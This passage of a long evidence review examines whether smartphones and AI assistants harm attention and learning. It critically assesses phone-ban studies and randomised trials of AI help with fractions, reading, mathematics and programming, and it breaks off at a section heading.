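In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 467 people to block the internet on their phones for two weeks, either immediately or after a two-week wait. Participants could still call, text and go online on a computer.

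The people who started immediately improved on a computer test of sustained attention, compared with those still waiting. The researchers likened the gain to reversing about ten years of age-related decline. They also reported that 91% of participants improved on at least one of three outcomes (attention, mental health and well-being). But if each score were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, independently of the others, 87.5% of people would improve on at least one, so the comparison with the waiting group is much better evidence.

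Participants had volunteered to give up mobile internet and knew when it was blocked, which may have made them try harder on the test. Only about a quarter kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days. This would normally make the effect look smaller than it is, but it also suggests that few people would stick to a block. People who lost mobile internet also spent more time exercising, outdoors and with friends, which partly explained the improvements, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from having fewer interruptions.

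If the result is right, phones impair attention from day to day, but the harm may not last. Two weeks is a short time to recover from years of damage, so it seems more likely that people had kept their ability to concentrate and their phones were getting in the way.

### What happened when schools banned phones

Studies of school phone bans have much larger samples and measure the kind of test scores that started the argument. The best-designed study, however, took place in universities. Researchers in India randomly assigned nearly 17,000 students, in groups, either to leave their phones in a box at the start of each lecture or to carry on as usual. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can classroom cell phone bans boost grades* reports that the ban raised grades by 0.07 standard deviations, and by about twice as much among weaker students, but had little effect in science and engineering. The Hechinger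 Report notes that these classrooms had few laptops or tablets, so the ban may have removed nearly every digital distraction.

No one has run a large randomised trial of phone bans in schools. Instead, researchers compare how scores changed in schools where a ban reduced phone use a lot with how they changed in similar schools where it reduced phone use less. This accounts for anything that affected both groups equally, such as a harder exam, but not for anything else that happened only in the first group.

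*The Educational Impacts of School Phone Bans* (Lichand, Moreno-Louzada and colleagues, 2026) compared schools in Rio de Janeiro that had been lax about phones before a citywide ban with schools that had already been strict. Scores rose by 0.06 standard deviations more in the lax schools. The paper suggests that the full effect of the ban could be as large as 0.2 standard deviations, but that estimate depends on a long extrapolation. The share of schools where head teachers recalled most or all pupils using phones in class fell from 52% to 19% in the lax group and from 40% to 15% in the strict group. The estimate of the full effect is based on the 8-point difference between those falls of 33 and 25 percentage points.

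*The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (Figlio and Özek, 2025) used a similar method in a large Florida district, comparing schools where pupils had used phones heavily with schools where they had not. The other two American studies compared schools that adopted lockable phone pouches with similar schools that did not. For *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026) had only average scores for each school, while Burland and colleagues followed 3.3 million individual students.

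| Study | Place | Effect on grades or test scores, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge at Wharton | India, universities | +0.07 |
| Lichand and colleagues | Rio de Janeiro, ages about 11 to 15 | +0.06 |
| Figlio and Özek | Florida, one district | about +0.016 overall, +0.03 by the second spring |
| Allcott and colleagues | United States | close to 0 (high schools +0.024, middle schools slightly negative) |
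| Burland and colleagues | United States | about +0.01 a year |

(Figlio and Özek report gains of 0.6 and 1.1 percentile points, converted here at the rate that Allcott and colleagues use.)

Older studies from Europe are just as mixed. Lichand and colleagues cite gains of 0.07 standard deviations in England, mostly among low achievers, and about 0.10 in Spain, but none in Sweden.

Researchers disagree about whether the American gains matter. The combined gain in Burland and colleagues' study was 0.0087 standard deviations. Barshay (2026) notes in *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains* that her graduate teachers considered even a tenth of a standard deviation quite small. Tom Kane, an economist who led the study, replied that a pouch costs only about $25, while tutoring costs thousands per student. His team equates the gain to one or two extra weeks of teaching a year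 and argues that it could add up.

Kane is probably right that pouches are good value if the effect is real. But the gain is too small to suggest that phones in class caused most of the fall in scores. Even if students gained 0.01 standard deviations every year for ten years and kept all of it, the total would be 0.1, about a third of what American 13-year-olds lost between 2013 and 2024.

Pupils did use their phones much less, so poor enforcement can't fully explain the small effects. In Allcott and colleagues' survey, teachers said the share of pupils using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% to 13% after their schools adopted pouches. But many comparison schools had milder restrictions, and pupils could still play games or message each other on school laptops. Bans also cover only the school day. Figlio told The Hechinger Report that phones could still be doing a lot of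 harm through lost sleep and careless studying, even if bans do little to reverse it.

Higher scores after a ban also do not necessarily mean pupils were concentrating better. In Florida, nearly half of the gain in middle and high schools seems to have come from fewer unexcused absences. Allcott and colleagues found no improvement in how well pupils said they paid attention in class.

### The dispute between Haidt and his critics

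Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed *The Anxious Generation* for Nature in 2024. She objected that most of the research is correlational, that the associations are small or absent, and that unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones more often. She was writing about mental health, but her last objection also applies to thinking, because a pupil who finds reading difficult has more reason than most to pick up a phone instead.

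Amy Orben, a Cambridge psychologist who has also written about "digital diets", has pointed out that people raised similar alarms about radio and television, and that researchers tend to start from scratch with each new technology. She was also part of the team behind *Impact of digital screen media activity on functional brain organization in late childhood* (Miller, Mills and colleagues, 2023), which analysed data on nearly 12,000 American children aged 9 to 12. The team found no meaningful link between screen use and the way regions of the children's brains worked together. This is useful evidence against dramatic claims of "rewiring", but many of the children were too young to have had a phone for long, and brain scans only indirectly measure how well someone thinks.

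Haidt replies that such studies compare individuals, whereas phones change whole groups. A pupil without a phone still sits among classmates who have one. PISA data provide some support for this. More than one in four students said devices distracted their classmates in most or all science lessons, and these students scored lower. But rowdiness or bad teaching may cause both the distraction and the low scores.

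School bans are a good test of the group explanation because they take phones away from everyone at once. If distracted classmates were a major cause of the decline, scores should have risen by more than they did after the bans. The ban studies can't rule out Haidt's view that the harm builds up over a whole childhood, mostly outside school. On thinking skills, though, his critics currently have the stronger case, because nobody has shown an effect of phones nearly large enough to explain the fall in scores.

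### Do devices protect older adults?

The most reassuring study in this area also has the problem Odgers raises about who chooses to use the technology. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) compares the fear of "digital dementia" with the opposite idea of a "technological reserve", that using technology might help keep an ageing mind resilient. The participants in its 57 studies were about 69 years old on average.

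People who used digital technology had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment than those who didn't. If 20 in every 100 non-users were impaired, about 10 in every 100 users would be. But people with failing memories tend to give up things like online banking and video calls, and this alone could produce a gap between users and non-users.

Studies that follow people over time reduce this problem, and in those the rate of decline was only 26% lower among users. The two figures come from different sets of studies and measure different things, but a smaller gap would be expected if selection explained part of the larger one. These studies don't remove the problem completely, because dementia develops for years before diagnosis, and a person in the early stages may already have stopped learning to use new devices. The association remained after researchers adjusted for education, income and health,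 but they couldn't adjust for undetected decline.

The result may be reassuring about older people, but it is much less informative about the young. These adults learned to read, calculate and find their way long before they owned a smartphone, so the study can't show what happens to people who have one while learning those skills.

### Distraction or offloading?

A phone can affect thinking by distracting a person from a task or by doing part of the task for them. Only the second is offloading. One way to tell them apart is to take the phone away. A distracted student should then do better, while a driver who relies on the phone for directions should do worse, at least at first.

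The experiments on mere presence and the studies of school bans looked for improvement when phones were removed, so they are studies of distraction. In the mere-presence experiments, the phone lay silent and face down, so participants weren't using it to think for them. Castelo and colleagues' trial removed maps and search engines along with the feeds, but the researchers measured attention and well-being, not whether people got better at remembering facts or routes. Benge and Scullin's meta-analysis covers technology use of every kind, and the falls in PISA scores can't be traced to either distraction or offloading.

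Studies of AI mostly examine different mental abilities than studies of older technologies do. In Žnidarič and colleagues' collection of papers on the harms of digital technology, the 563 empirical papers on older technologies most often tested attention, while the 21 on AI concentrated on critical thinking, creativity and similar abilities. The AI papers rarely cited the older work.

The findings about phones therefore don't transfer easily to AI. A student who has a chatbot write an essay may give the screen their full attention and still do hardly any of the thinking, so the small effects of phone bans don't show that this use of AI is harmless. The fall in test scores isn't evidence against AI either, since about half of the decline in reading between 2015 and 2025, and more than half of the decline in mathematics, had happened by the 2022 tests, before ChatGPT was released.

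Lost practice is the most plausible link between the effects of smartphones and those of AI chatbots. If phones did make teenagers worse at reading long texts, it may be because they spent less time reading them, and a chatbot that summarises every long text could have the same effect. To test this, researchers would need to measure how well people read, write or solve problems without AI after they have become used to having it.

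## Do people do worse once the AI is taken away?

Researchers have tested this in short experiments, giving people an AI for ten or twenty minutes, then taking it away and testing them without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three such experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited through an online panel. People who had used the AI did worse afterwards than people who had not, but it is less clear that the AI made anyone worse than they were before.

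### Fractions and reading

In Experiment 1, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, starting with sums like 3/5 + 1/4 and progressing to problems with several steps. About half, chosen at random, had a chat window running GPT-5. The model already had each problem and its solution in its prompt, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The window then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People could skip any problem, their pay didn't depend on their score, and anyone who gave a wrong answer saw the correct solution.

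The AI group solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the controls solved 73% and skipped 11% (d = −0.42 for the difference in problems solved). But Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, and an AI user who couldn't add fractions could still pass by copying from the AI. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 41 of the 163 controls and only 6 of the 191 AI users. If all the excluded people had scored zero on the final problems, both groups would have averaged about 55%. That assumption is extreme, since some of them had probably just failed the attention check, but the exclusions could explain much of the gap.

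Liu and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and fixed it in Experiment 2. They recruited 667 new people, gave everyone three easy problems before anyone had the AI, and excluded those who got all three wrong. The exclusion rules now removed similar shares of both groups (12% and 13%). The controls also had a side panel of worked solutions they had already seen, which was removed before the test so that both groups lost something from their screens. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% of problems and the controls 77% (d = −0.19), or one fewer problem solved for every five or six people. The AI group skipped 10% of problems and the controls 7%, a difference that was no longer statistically significant.

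Experiment 3 replaced fractions with reading questions of the kind used in the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each question gave two short texts and asked how the writer of one would respond to the other. After five practice questions, the AI group got 76% of the last three right and the controls got 89%. The AI group skipped 8% and the controls 1%.

The solve rates count a skipped problem as a failure, a point made by the organiser of *Persistence Study Results*, an online community project that reuses the materials. The last column of the table excludes skipped problems.

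| Experiment | People analysed | Solved (AI / controls) | Skipped (AI / controls) | Solved, of those attempted (AI / controls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 307 | 57% / 73% | 20% / 11% | 71% / 82% |
| 2, fractions | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 79% / 83% |
| 3, reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 83% / 90% |

So skipping accounts for part of each gap, but the AI users also got more wrong when they tried. (This comparison is rougher than the others, because the people who skip a problem are probably those most likely to get it wrong.)

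Experiment 2 gives the best estimate for fractions because it has the largest sample and the fairest exclusions. Its 6-point gap after about ten minutes is still notable, though much smaller than the 16-point gap in Experiment 1.

### People who asked for answers

The best-known finding from these experiments is that the people harmed were those who used the AI to get answers. At the end of Experiment 2, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had mainly used it.

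| Main use of the AI | Share of AI group | Solved alone at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 61% | 65% |
| Hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Didn't use it | 12% | 89% |
| (Controls) | – | 77% |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern isn't necessarily causal, because people chose how to use the AI. Those who ignored it practised alone, just as the controls did, yet scored 12 points higher. Since they didn't use the AI, the gap is probably because they were better at fractions or more determined to begin with. It is as large as the gap between the controls and the people who asked for answers, and twice as large as the effect of being given the AI.

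The groups' scores on the three easy problems at the start didn't differ significantly, which is some evidence against a large difference in skill. But someone who finds fractions easy and someone who barely copes with them could both solve three one-step problems, and the scores are little help in judging who was motivated to work.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) found direct signs of this kind of selection in a later experiment on fractions. People who were less confident of doing the task without AI, or who enjoyed hard thinking less, asked for complete answers more often and scored lower on the final test. Maier and colleagues also gave some participants, chosen at random, feedback on how they were using the AI. Those participants asked for complete answers less often and did better afterwards. This is stronger evidence that the type of use matters,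 although the feedback could have helped in other ways.

The randomised result allows a rough estimate of the loss among the 61% who wanted answers. If having the AI made no difference to people who asked for hints or ignored it, the whole 6-point gap comes from those who wanted answers, and they lost about 10 points on average. If the AI harmed the others too, those who wanted answers lost less than that.

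### Impairment or missed practice?

Liu and colleagues write that AI "impairs" independent performance, which suggests that people lost an ability they had. A simpler explanation is that the controls got a useful refresher that the AI users largely missed. The controls did 11 or 12 fraction problems by themselves and saw the solution whenever they went wrong, while many of the AI users copied answers. Most adults haven't multiplied fractions for years, and Liu and colleagues chose fractions partly because people improve at them with practice.

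The details of the test make practice look even more important. Its first problem, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was identical to a practice problem, and the sum 2/3 + 1/4 appeared in two of the three test problems. Controls who had already worked it out had a head start. In Experiment 2, the instructions also encouraged the controls to use pen and paper and take their time, but told the AI group to feel free to ask for answers, so some AI users may have reached the test with nothing to write on.

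Liu and colleagues reply, in effect, that people who asked for answers got worse compared with their own earlier performance, because their solve rate fell by 10 points between the first three problems and the last three. But the first three were all one-step sums, and two of the last three had several steps, so the drop isn't evidence of lost skill. The controls' scores barely changed, which could mean they had improved enough to offset the added difficulty.

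Liu and colleagues' experiments could not separate the two explanations, because none included a third group that spent the ten minutes on something unrelated. If the AI users did worse than that group, the AI would have impaired them, but if they did about the same, they would only have missed the practice.

An experiment with logic puzzles comes closer, because it tested people on similar problems before and after a period when some of them could use AI. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, asked 124 American graduates to put six objects in order using five clues. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in one of three randomly assigned groups, then alone again. One group had no AI. The other two could pay to have a simulated AI reveal where one object belonged, at a price of 0.1 of a point per request in one group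 and 0.18 in the other. A solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents, so each request cost less than 3 cents.

People asked for help an average of 6.7 times when it was cheap and 3.3 times when it was expensive. The difference is large, but requests varied so much from person to person that the result (p < 0.10 on a one-sided test) missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. This is tentative evidence that people offload more when offloading is cheaper.

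All three groups improved. They started at around 2 correct placements per minute and gained 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with expensive AI and 1.32 with cheap AI. The gap between no AI and cheap AI was again only suggestive. In the final phase the groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-AI group took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the no-AI group. This looks like slower learning, and there is no sign that the average AI user lost any skill.

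Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent more of the middle phase thinking before they asked for help improved more, while the number of requests made no difference. This fits the idea that improvement depends on practice. But people chose how long to think, so the extra thinking may not have caused the improvement, and the link's margin of error included zero once the researchers accounted for the price of help.

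If unassisted scores depend on practice, an AI that adds practice should raise them. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparent case of this. People first answered a maths problem themselves, and some then spent five minutes discussing it with an AI tutor. On similar problems without help, the tutored group got about 59% right and the controls about 42%. But the controls had neither feedback nor the extra five minutes, so a textbook might have helped as much, and nearly half of the 614 recruits failed the checks on attention and authenticity. The result still counts against the idea that contact with an AI is harmful in itself.

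Missed practice is therefore the better explanation for the fraction results. Liu's comments also fit this explanation. She told Live Science, in *10 minutes is all it takes for AI assistance to erode your motivation*, that people who get answers from AI may "develop less robust independent capability", which describes a skill that fails to grow. The reading results fit less well, because five practice questions can't teach an adult much about reading, though they may teach the format.

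### Did people give up sooner?

Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence that doesn't depend on ability. They argue that because there was no penalty for wrong answers, anyone who skipped had decided not to try. But someone who doesn't know how to start a three-step fraction problem has little reason to type in a random fraction. People who have practised less will more often not know how to start, so missed practice could raise the skip rate without any change in motivation.

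The reading task is a better test of motivation because the questions were multiple choice, so anyone could guess. Liu and colleagues also counted answers given in under five seconds as skips, since nobody could have read the texts that fast. The AI group skipped more, but the difference comes from about 20 skips out of 255 answers. When the researchers dropped the two lowest scorers from the AI group, its skip rate fell from 8% to 6%, still significantly above the controls' 1%. The effect is probably real, but it comes from a small number of people.

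Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why AI might make people give up. People may get used to seeing tasks finished in seconds, so working alone starts to feel unreasonably slow. People who never struggle by themselves may also not find out what they can do, so they quit problems they could have solved. The experiments didn't measure how hard the work felt or how well people judged their own ability, so they can't show that either explanation is right.

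Maier and colleagues measured both. After the unaided test, people who had had ordinary access to the AI rated their mental effort at 7.8 out of 9, compared with 7.6 for people who had never had it, a difference that could easily be chance. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how accurately they predicted their test scores. This is evidence against both mechanisms, at least over a single session, but it isn't strong. Most people in the experiment never asked for a complete answer, so few of them had the experience that is supposed to cause the problem.

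*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) offers some indirect support for the first idea. Its participants overestimated how much effort tasks would take without AI, but not with it. People who overestimate the effort of working alone may well give up too early. This doesn't show that using AI caused the mistake, since participants may have overestimated the effort of mental arithmetic before they ever used AI.

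People may also simply have been annoyed. They were doing a dull task for fixed pay, and the AI was taken away without warning. The flyingpenguin blog post *Skinner's AI* compares the result to extinction, behavioural psychologists' term for the change in behaviour when a reward stops. Removing the controls' side panel was meant to account for this, but losing tips they had already read is very different from losing a machine that does the work.

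### Does the result replicate?

Maier and colleagues' experiment is the closest to an independent replication. They registered their predictions in advance and gave 704 people in the UK ten fraction problems to practise on, then six to solve without help. The 137 people who had practised with ordinary AI access solved 62% of the final problems, and the 146 who had practised without AI solved 65%. The difference is in the same direction as the one Liu and colleagues found, but it isn't statistically significant.

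That isn't a failed replication, because with groups of this size the researchers had only about an even chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in Experiment 2. They had also made offloading less likely by having their assistant give guidance by default and supply the full answer only on request. Of the people with ordinary access, 39% requested a full answer at least once, whereas 61% of people in Liu and colleagues' experiment used the AI mainly for answers.

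Maier and colleagues think that having to ask explicitly discouraged people from asking. It may matter as much that they told people beforehand that a test without AI was coming, whereas Liu and colleagues didn't say when the AI would disappear. People who expect to need a skill later may make sure they practise it, like the students who were warned of a memory test in Grinschgl's copying experiments.

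The community project behind *Persistence Study Results* won't settle the matter. Its organiser calls it "not a serious replication", and it recruits whoever is interested enough to take part.

### Minutes, weeks and years

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, and they say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days. It could fade because the AI users settle back into working alone, which three test problems are too few to reveal, or because the controls forget what they had just practised. A second test a day later would be cheap to run and would show whether the gap lasted.

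The paper also warns that, if such effects accumulate over months and years, they could produce a generation of learners who have lost the disposition to struggle. The experiments provide no evidence on whether the effects accumulate. The effect can't simply repeat with every session, because losing 6 points each time would leave the average person unable to solve any fraction problems after about 13 sessions. But missed practice could add up, so that a learner who copies answers every week falls further behind classmates who don't, even if the learner's own skill never declines. An adult who already has the skill might only get rusty.

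*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and thinking, notes that most of the evidence covers minutes to weeks. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes a study at the longer end of that range, in which people who trained at a game with AI help available on demand learned less than other participants. The gap was still there weeks after the training ended. Missed practice can therefore have effects that outlast the session, at least when people are learning something new over a longer period. It is unknown whether copying answers to fraction problems for ten minutes would still have any effect a week later.

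## Do students and beginners learn less with AI?

The adults in Liu and colleagues' experiments had presumably all been taught fractions at school, so by using AI they may have missed no more than a refresher. Pupils who are new to a topic have more to lose, because they need practice to acquire the skill in the first place. Researchers have now run more than a dozen randomised trials with students and other learners. AI users learned less than people without AI in some trials, about the same amount in others, and more in the rest.

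### The skill a person has and the skill being formed

Fan formalizes what beginners have at stake by distinguishing two states. For any given skill, a person is in the "stock" state if their ability is largely formed and they use AI to apply it, and in the "formation" state if the ability is still developing. An engineer might be in the stock state for a programming language she has used for ten years and, at the same time, in the formation state for a library she installed this morning.

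Fan also distinguishes four things that are easy to confuse. Z is the kind of assistance a learner gets, from full answers to hints to feedback on the learner's own attempt. A is the resulting division of labour, or how much of the planning, writing, checking and correcting the learner does. Y is the immediate output, such as a finished essay. ΔK is learning, the change in unassisted ability from K₀ to K₁, and a good measure of it would cover whether the ability lasts and carries over to new problems.

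Fan's "stock–formation gap" is a gap in measurement. Trials measure changes in people's abilities (ΔK), mostly among students. AI companies' records come mostly from skilled people and show what they produce (Y), but not ΔK. Anthropic, which makes Claude, classified 574,740 student conversations and found that in about 47% of them the student gave an instruction and took the output with little further engagement. Those students may have missed a lot of practice, but the records don't show what they could do afterwards.

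### A mathematics trial in Turkey

In the best-known trial, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of GPT-4 in the mathematics lessons of nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. PNAS published the paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, in 2025. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail.

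Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam with no books or devices. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways. The control group had their textbooks and notes. A second group also had a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT. The third group had a "tutor" version, instructed to give hints but never the full solution. Teachers had also given the tutor the correct answer to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

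| Practised with | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without AI (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

(The scores for the AI groups are the control average plus the effect that the researchers estimated.)

The chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%, but students who had practised with the chatbot then scored 17% lower than the controls in the exam. Because the controls' average was low, that 17% was a gap of 5.4 marks out of 100, with a margin of error from about 1 mark to 10. The effect size was about −0.19, which is conventionally considered small.

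The tutor removed nearly all of the deficit, but students who used it did no better than the controls, even though they had scored more than twice as high in practice. Students couldn't tell how much they had learned. The chatbot group didn't think the chatbot had hurt their performance, and the tutor group thought the tutor had improved theirs.

The students' most common message to the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?" When the researchers sent it that question ten times for each practice problem, its answers were correct only 51% of the time. The chatbot could therefore have harmed students by teaching them wrong methods or by letting them copy answers instead of practising. Bastani and colleagues think copying is the more likely explanation, because students did not do detectably worse on exam problems when the chatbot had often made reasoning errors on the practice versions.

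That evidence is good but not conclusive. In the same analysis, the estimated harm for a problem that the chatbot always got right was 3.5 marks, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Taken at face value, that estimate means the chatbot's errors account for about a third of the total harm. Current models would rarely get school mathematics wrong, so that part of the harm should be gone. But a chatbot that is always right is even more tempting to copy from.

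It is also unclear which feature of the tutor protected the students, because unlike the chatbot it both withheld solutions and had the right answers. Laptop distraction probably does not explain the chatbot group's results, because the tutor group had laptops too.

The trial suggests that students got less out of the sessions than their classmates did, not that they lost mathematical ability. They took the exam straight after practising, so the trial can't show how long the difference lasted.

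### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a larger effect among working adults. They recruited 52 programmers. Anthropic, the company behind the study, describes them as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They were beginners only in that none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. In Fan's terms, they were in the formation state for Trio, even if they had long known Python.

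Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks with Trio and were told to work as fast as they could. Half of them, chosen at random, had an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the AI group scored 4.15 points lower.

Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, though 4.15 out of 27 is nearer 15%. Their figure is a share of all the marks available, whereas the 17% from Turkey is a share of the control group's score, so the two aren't directly comparable. In standard deviations, the programmers' gap (d = 0.74) is about four times as large as the students'. But the study had only 52 people, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

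The AI didn't save a significant amount of time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But everyone in the AI group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 controls ran out of time on the second. The controls still learned more, as the theory of desirable difficulties predicts. Their lead was largest on questions about finding faults in code, probably because they had run into more errors and had to fix them alone.

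Shen and Tamkin then watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
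| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

This table is a weak basis for advice because its top row describes only two people. Everyone also chose their own way of working, so the contrast between patterns is only descriptive, as *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of programming practice, points out. The people who kept asking the AI to fix errors were the slowest and scored the lowest, but some may simply have been struggling.

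The table also shows less benefit from AI than it seems to. Weighted by size, the six groups averaged about 51%, which implies that the controls averaged about 66% to 68%. The seven people who asked only about concepts did about as well as people with no AI, so at best their way of using it avoided a loss.

In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people forbidden to use AI on the first recruitment platform used it anyway, and about 25% still did so after stricter warnings. The researchers then changed platforms and used screen recordings to check that it had stopped. Online trials without such checks may understate the effect of AI if some people in the control group are using it too.

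### Better work without more knowledge

AI can also improve people's work without improving their knowledge. Fan describes a 2025 experiment by another researcher named Fan and colleagues, in which 117 students wrote essays. Those who had ChatGPT wrote better essays, but there was no detectable difference in how much they learned about the subject or how well they could apply it. Activity logs showed that they monitored their own work less, which the researchers called "metacognitive laziness". This had not yet done any detectable harm to their learning.

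Wiles and colleagues reported a similar result for consultants with no technical background who used AI for data science. According to Shen and Tamkin, Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an "exoskeleton" because the consultants lost their extra ability when they no longer had the tool. The consultants failed to learn from the AI, which is different from losing skills they already had. Whether they would have learned more by doing the work without AI is a separate question, and some might not have managed it at all.

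Barcaui's 2025 trial points to a lasting deficit. Of 120 students, those who studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who studied in the traditional way. The delay is much longer than in most of these trials, and students couldn't revise because the test was a surprise. The scores alone can't show whether the chatbot users learned less to begin with or forgot more.

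People may also learn less from chatbots than from search engines, the tool chatbots most often replace. Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting?*, randomly assigned people to spend eight days learning about nutrition with either ChatGPT or Google Search, with Google's AI summaries switched off. On average the ChatGPT group learned less, especially on questions that required them to apply or evaluate what they knew. ChatGPT tended to give people finished products, such as meal plans, with less explanation of the principles behind them.

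### Trials in which AI raised learning

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found instead that students with access to ChatGPT learned more. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT alongside the usual sources. These students scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher than the others on a test without AI immediately afterwards. A week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead on a second test and wrote clearer, more relevant essays without help.

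Some of the first result may reflect cheating. Students who had been allowed AI were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules during the first test, for reasons that aren't clear. Contractor and Reyes estimate that the extra rule-breaking accounts for at most about a third of the gain.

The most likely reason for the contrast with Turkey is that the AI took over different work. The Turkish students had it solve problems, then took an exam on solving problems. The Middlebury students mostly asked ChatGPT to explain things. When they did have it draft text for them, they were handing over writing, while the test covered the subject matter. The AI group spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. Even the students who had ChatGPT do the work scored slightly above the controls on the second test (by 0.19 standard deviations, which could be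 chance). Those who used it for explanations scored 0.29 above the controls, and the difference between the two ChatGPT groups is well within the margin of error.

Students in the bottom quarter by grades or admissions test scores gained least, only 0.05 or 0.06 standard deviations. Yunus, Gay and Lee (2025), in *From Co-Design to Metacognitive Laziness*, also noticed a widening gap between strong and weak students in a chatbot pilot at a vocational college in Singapore, though students showed no significant improvement overall.

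Contractor and Reyes also collected 13 other randomised trials with students. They included only trials that tested students without AI and compared them with a group that had not used it, so this is the most relevant collection for judging how well students perform unaided. When they combined these trials with their own results, students who had used AI scored an average of 0.18 standard deviations higher than those who had not.

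Teachers led the sessions in two of the larger trials in the collection. In Sierra Leone, 48 mathematics classes with 1,763 pupils either continued as normal or used the Guided Learning mode of Google's Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks. The Gemini classes finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead. Google's own LearnLM team ran the trial, so an independent replication would be useful. In Nigeria, secondary students who practised English with a chatbot under a teacher's guidance scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on a test designed for the study and 0.21 higher on their ordinary school exam. These sessions took place after school, so the additional teaching may explain part of the gain.

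The estimates behind the average of 0.18 vary widely, from −0.19 for the plain chatbot in Turkey to 0.86 in a small trial with engineering material. Four small trials with medical and dental students range from −0.07 to 0.67. Many of the trials contribute more than one estimate to the average, and 4 of the 26 estimates come from Contractor and Reyes's own experiment. Together, the trials are good evidence that AI doesn't generally prevent students from learning, but they are a poor basis for predicting what would happen in any particular classroom.

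People can also learn from AI-written material without using a chatbot. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to practise mathematics with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, but its gains did not differ significantly from the tutor group's, so the study doesn't show that ChatGPT's help was better.

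### What the meta-analyses measure

Other meta-analyses report much larger benefits. Fan cites Deng and colleagues (2025), who put the average effect of ChatGPT at 0.7, and Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), who put the effect of AI in mathematics education at 0.42, with a plausible range of 0.13 to 0.72. (Both use Hedges' g, which is nearly the same as Cohen's d.) Strohmaier and colleagues also found signs of substantial publication bias, so the true figure is probably lower.

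An average like this means little unless the students were tested without AI. In the Turkish trial, the plain chatbot raised practice scores by about 0.48 standard deviations and the tutor raised them by about 1.26. Those gains alone would place both among the more successful interventions in education, but on the exam, which students took without AI, the effects were −0.19 and −0.01. In one of the trials that Contractor and Reyes collected, children learning to program did 1.67 standard deviations better while they had an AI code generator, but 0.05 worse on a test without it straight afterwards.

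Fan describes Deng's 0.7 as a gain in performance, so it shouldn't be quoted as evidence that students know more. Fan also reports that reviews which separate the two kinds of outcome find a short-term boost, but that it is uncertain whether it transfers. The 0.18 is a better estimate of how much students learn, despite its problems.

Better models may make little difference to how much students learn. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, another meta-analysis, found no significant difference between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used ChatGPT-4. The suggested explanation is that ordinary teaching tasks rarely need anything the older model couldn't do. Newer models can do far more than either, but it isn't obvious that people who are supposed to be practising benefit when a model does more of the work.

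### Which kinds of use do the harm?

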